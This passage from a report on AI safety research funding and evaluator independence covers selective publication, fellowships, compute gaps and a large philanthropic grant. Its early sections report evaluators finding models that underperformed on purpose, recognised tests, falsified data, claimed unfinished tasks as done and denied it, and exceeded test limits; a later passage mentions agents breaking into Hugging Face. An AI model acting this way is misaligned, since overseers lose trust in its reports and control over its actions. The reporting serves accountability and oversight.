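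OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, as critics say. Mowshowitz makes this point but still welcomes the program, because OpenAI invited outsiders in voluntarily. The follow-up that Transluce expects in early 2027 will be a better test of whether OpenAI will broaden the narrow terms.

### Unwelcome findings that companies allowed

Evaluators have published findings that the companies probably disliked. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from AI doing its own research was low, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

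METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but the models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold that the company had set. Anthropic had the right to redact the review but could not stop METR from publishing it.

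Apollo Research has also published unflattering results about both companies' models. It found that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did badly on purpose and often seemed to know it was being tested. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks, and denied what it had done. But it judged that the OpenAI model was probably not capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming, so OpenAI had some reason to welcome the report as a whole.

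AI companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new model saw failures that OpenAI's tests had missed, and that the company suspended access to the model. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testers had found incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of a test. Companies may make such disclosures partly out of self-interest, since they can earn trust and a company may prefer to announce an incident before someone else does.

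These examples show that some unwelcome findings become public, but not what share of them. Suppose evaluators and employees have published 12 findings that embarrassed AI companies. Those 12 reports would look the same whether they covered every such finding or only 12 of 60, with the other 48 unpublished.

### A record of what stays unpublished

Medicine shows how a full list of studies can settle the question. American drug companies had to register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration before using them to get a drug approved. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, compared 74 registered trials with what had appeared in journals:

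| The regulator's view of the result | Trials | Published as the regulator saw them | Published as positive despite this | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the regulator considered only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. Readers could not have discovered this by studying the published trials more carefully, because most of the bias came from trials that were never published or whose results were presented misleadingly.

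A similar register for AI would require companies to list each safety evaluation before it began, including the model, the question and the evaluator. Companies would later have to report whether the evaluator finished, what it asked to publish, and any redactions, delays or refusals. An independent body could hold the confidential details and publish totals. Outsiders could then compare how often companies blocked unfavorable and favorable findings.

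METR's table of redacted evidence and Transluce's promise to list refused requests would supply part of such a record, but only for the projects those groups do. The public also needs to know about evaluators a company turned away and studies by its own staff that no outsider saw. Staff run too many informal experiments to register every one, but a company could start with the tests it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release.

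Even a complete register would not show which findings researchers had softened before anyone asked them to. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in admitted that concern about future access had affected some of their wording. An independent body could look for such softening by comparing first drafts with published reports, if evaluators had to deposit a draft before the company saw it.

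## Does sponsorship strengthen or drain universities and nonprofits?

Researchers outside the companies can usually publish more freely than company employees, but they have less money and computing power. Sponsorship could give them more of both, or it could draw the best of them into company jobs.

### What each kind of institution can do

The table compares typical conditions, though they vary a lot within each column.

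| | Company labs | Universities | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Billions of dollars a quarter at Anthropic, for all purposes | £50,000 to £1 million per project from The Alignment Project | Over $70 million for Redwood Research, $68 million for Epoch AI |
| Computing power | Enough to train the most advanced models | Small budgets, credits and donated computing | Enough for small and medium experiments |
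| Model access | All of the company's own models, before and after release | Mostly public and open-weight models | The same, plus unreleased models for a few invited evaluators |
| Pay | High salaries and company shares | Salaries or student stipends | $155,000 to $285,000 a year in one residency, without company shares |
| Time horizon | Often the next model release | Several years for a doctorate, longer for a tenured professor | Two or three years per large grant |
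| Choice of questions | The employer's priorities | Wide for professors, narrower for students | Wide, if a funder agrees |

The figures for Redwood and Epoch are recent commitments by Coefficient Giving. The residency is a new program at MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers. Residents work on their own ideas for 6 to 24 months with no preset limit on computing, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), but the program has at most 30 places a year.

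Company labs are best placed to study how their newest models behave in daily use. For example, OpenAI's staff noticed failures in a new model that the company's tests had missed. No university could have done this, because it depended on employees using the model inside the company.

The Alignment Project's grant to Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and their colleagues pays for work that suits a university, because it takes economic theory and patience and may never lead to a product. According to UK AISI, they are modeling how an AI system's behavior adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates.

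METR and Redwood Research were well placed to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they had people with the right skills and no competing product. OpenAI could have investigated alone, but people outside the company would have had less reason to believe its findings.

University researchers can lack freedom even without a company sponsor, because a supervisor can narrow a student's research. Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics. One, a doctoral student, said an advisor only wanted to improve test scores and achieve human-level AI. The student planned to fit in other questions while "making it still look like an AI research PhD".

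### Unequal computing power

An Anthropic fellow gets about $60,000 for computing over four months, and fellows at MATS get about $2,000 a week. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $60,000 on computing and infrastructure every 50 seconds. Much of that served customers, so the gap in research computing is smaller, but still very large.

These budgets pay for many experiments on finished models, but not for training an advanced model from scratch or testing how a safety method's effects change as models grow. The Alignment Project offers some grantees cloud computing and model credits for what UK AISI calls experiments "beyond typical academic reach", but its largest grant of £1 million would still be tiny by company standards.

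Chesterman and Loy argue that universities cannot compete with companies at the technological frontier and should not try. They want universities to judge the quality of research, check that others can reproduce it, and act as a counterweight to private interests. They illustrate the shift toward companies with the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which went partly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind. But half of that prize went to David Baker of the University of Washington, so the prize is also evidence that university research can still lead. Checking companies' research is also hard in practice, because reproducing an experiment can take as much computing power as the original.

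Some safety research has larger expenses than computing. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a purely computational paper cost less than $1,000. Another had planned a study of how people interact with AI, using methods from neuroscience, that would have cost about $300,000, but dropped it after losing a major grant. Most of the cost of such work usually comes from recruiting people and measuring their responses.

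### Has company money enlarged outside research?

Companies have paid for a substantial amount of outside research. Anthropic planned its first fellowship for 10 to 15 people and has now supported more than 200. By comparison, MATS had trained 446 fellows in the four years before its summer 2026 program. OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project is enough to fund about 12 of its 60 projects at the average grant size.

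Some of this research would have gone ahead anyway. To estimate how much, someone could follow up the teams that the Alignment Project rejected at the last stage, when it turned down 41 of 101 full applications. Their ideas were good enough to get that far, so their progress would suggest what the winners would have done without a grant.

Suppose 30 of the 41 eventually found money elsewhere. If the same share of OpenAI's 12 projects would have done so, only about three depended on OpenAI's money. If 10 of the 41 found other money, the number rises to about nine. Even these figures may be too high, because reviewers preferred the winners and other funders might have too. Nobody seems to have published a follow-up of the 41.

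Asking applicants whether their research would happen anyway is a poor substitute. Another UK AISI program, the Challenge Fund, calls for proposals for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", so every applicant has a reason to say their research depends on the grant.

OpenAI's grant probably added projects in the short run. The fund had already vetted the proposals when the money arrived, and would otherwise have had to reject some of them or make smaller grants. But no second round has followed, so the money has not yet led to a lasting program.

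Demand for training also far exceeds the supply. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 program and made about 120 offers. About 600 applicants for experimental research reached the stage where mentors chose fellows. Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants to its program, according to a guide that cleverhack cites. Many people probably applied to both programs, so adding the totals would count them twice.

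More money alone would not create places for all these people. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so a shortage of mentors would limit its growth even if it had plenty of money. Its mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as at nonprofits. The companies thus help train people for the whole field through a program they don't run, and this help may be harder to replace than their money.

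Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff shortage is the main limit on its impact. If so, a company grant adds little in a subject Coefficient already wants to fund, but it can add much more in one that philanthropists neglect. The 93 researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues rated lack of funding as the second-biggest practical barrier to studying people, after lack of time.

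### Where fellows go afterward

Anthropic uses fellowships to recruit employees. It has advertised for fellows who "would be interested in a full-time role" at the company, and in another advertisement it said that 25–50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. The table shows what the main programs report about their graduates.

| Program | Group | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
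| Anthropic Fellows | First cohort, planned for 10–15 people | Over 40% joined Anthropic |
| Anthropic Fellows | All past cohorts; more than 200 people have taken part | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on safety |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 36 people | 61% worked full-time on AI safety within five months |
| MATS, all programs | 446 people over four years | About 80% work in AI safety or security |
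| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | First group, September 2026 to February 2027 | None yet |

The share of fellows joining Anthropic has fallen slightly, from over 40% of the first cohort, but the number joining has grown from perhaps five to about 70, if all 200 fellows have finished. Anthropic says it has also helped many fellows find full-time safety work at other organizations, but it doesn't say how many, so outsiders can't tell how many of the rest stayed in the field.

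The MATS figures mix company and independent jobs, so a graduate on Anthropic's safety team and one at METR would both count toward the 80%. A 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni has separate columns for safety organizations and leading labs, but all four respondents from one cohort appear in both, so the columns can't show how many people joined companies. The survey was also voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer.

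Some MATS graduates have strengthened independent research. About 10% have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research, which now evaluates OpenAI's models. A third of the 36 people in the program's spring 2024 extension were doing independent research a few months later. But in 2024, three earlier graduates reported working on AI capabilities, one of them on the Anthropic team that does the first and largest stage of model training.

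Fellows often go to work for the organization that mentored them. Constellation, the nonprofit research center that runs the Astra Fellowship, quotes one former fellow who worked with METR during the program and joined it immediately afterward, and another whose work with a mentor led to a job at Redwood Research, where he now runs a team. Constellation chose these testimonials, but they suggest that nonprofits can hire through fellowships too, if they have enough mentors and can afford the salaries.

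A fellowship is partly a way into these jobs. When MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A company that supplies mentors gets to know promising researchers before most other employers do.

### Losses to independent research and gains to safety

Anthropic's fellowship could shrink independent research even though it trains new people. Suppose 70 of 200 fellows join Anthropic, including 30 who would otherwise have worked at universities or nonprofits. Suppose also that 40 of the other fellows take independent safety jobs they would not have found without the program. Independent research then gains 10 people overall. If only 20 fellows took such jobs, it would lose 10. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to tell which case is closer to the truth.

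When researchers leave universities and nonprofits for AI companies, safety can benefit even if independent research suffers. A researcher inside a company can examine a model before its release and may persuade colleagues to fix a fault. An engineer who is good at building safeguards can be especially useful there, because the company can put the safeguards into its products, whereas companies might not use even an excellent paper the engineer wrote at a university.

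Losing evaluators is more serious, because an evaluator who joins OpenAI can no longer give the public an independent opinion of OpenAI's models. METR already competes with the companies for researchers. Losing mentors also does extra damage, because each one could have trained several newcomers for independent work.

A researcher who joins a company may gain access to important evidence, but only while the job lasts, as OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak showed.

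People also move from companies to independent work. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Coefficient believes many company employees could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders of ambitious safety organizations. If enough employees do this, some people whom companies recruited and trained will later strengthen nonprofits.

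### How outside researchers see company research

The interviews by Bo and colleagues give some idea of how people outside the companies view this relationship. Fourteen of the 17 interviewees worked in universities, two in nonprofits and one in industry. The interviews were mainly about research that collects data from people, so they are only indirect evidence about sponsorship.

A policy manager at a nonprofit said that companies have business incentives to make their models look extremely robust. The manager worried that people trust company research because they assume "the AI labs have the best scientists". Two academics also doubted the rigor or neutrality of company research. Two interviewees considered a Facebook experiment published in 2014 an ethical failure. Facebook had changed what people saw in their news feeds to test the effect on their emotions.

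The interviewees did not want companies to stop doing research. They valued the companies' skilled staff and their data on how large numbers of people use AI. One academic thought companies "should be more academic" if they wanted their work to be rigorous. A student said the distrust was mutual, because some people in AI safety think much of the good research has come from outside traditional universities.

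Ethics review is one reason for companies and nonprofits to work with universities. Three interviewees from nonprofits and industry said that their sectors lacked formal review of research on people, which made risky studies difficult. A nonprofit manager got around this by paying for student fellowships at universities. Bo and colleagues suggest that nonprofits could also arrange for academics to study company data under independent ethical oversight. Access to that data would be more useful to universities than another small grant.

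Bo and colleagues also think that technical language in calls for proposals can discourage people from applying. They cite OpenAI's Superalignment grants and The Alignment Project as examples. If they are right, some research goes unsupported because nobody applies, and a list of rejected applications would miss it. But Bo and colleagues have all done research on people and would benefit from more funding for it.

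### Resolution

In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved up to $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the purpose is to put rigorous alignment research on a "(closer to) even footing" with the leading companies.

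Resolution will get a base of $108 million and will use a small part of it to support other organizations' alignment research and shared services for the field. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, so philanthropy can now provide large sums quickly.

The money could pay for a large staff. If Resolution employed 100 people at an average cost of $400,000 a year, for example, the base would last about 2.7 years with nothing spent on computing. Resolution says it pays well above what is normal at nonprofits and universities but won't match the shares that leading companies give their staff. This gives researchers another option for well-paid independent work, though those who care mainly about money would still choose a company.

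The entire $160 million, however, would cover only about a day and a half of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure. Resolution plans to run small and medium experiments, but no large training runs. It will also pay to use AI models that help its researchers with theory. If it buys this help from leading AI companies, some of Coefficient's money will go to them, and Resolution will depend on their permission to use the models.

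This plan makes sense for theoretical research. Resolution argues that AI can now make real progress on theory, and that theory offers better ways to check an answer than experiments aimed at raising scores. Other researchers can check a proof step by step, but a correct proof about a simplified system may not apply to a real one. To test whether it does, Resolution may need access to a company's most advanced models.

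Philanthropy can drain universities too. Resolution is recruiting theorists, many of whom probably work at universities, and it offers them better pay. Coefficient has approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. These moves may be good for safety, but a university has the same gap to fill whether a mathematician leaves for a nonprofit or for OpenAI.

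Coefficient will be Resolution's only funder at first, so Resolution will depend heavily on Coefficient's judgment. Resolution hopes to raise more from several sources once it has results, and expects that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's sale of shares to the public may bring much more money into the field. If Resolution accepts that money, its growth will depend partly on the success of AI companies. Its first test is hiring the people it wants, because the last $52 million depends partly on that.
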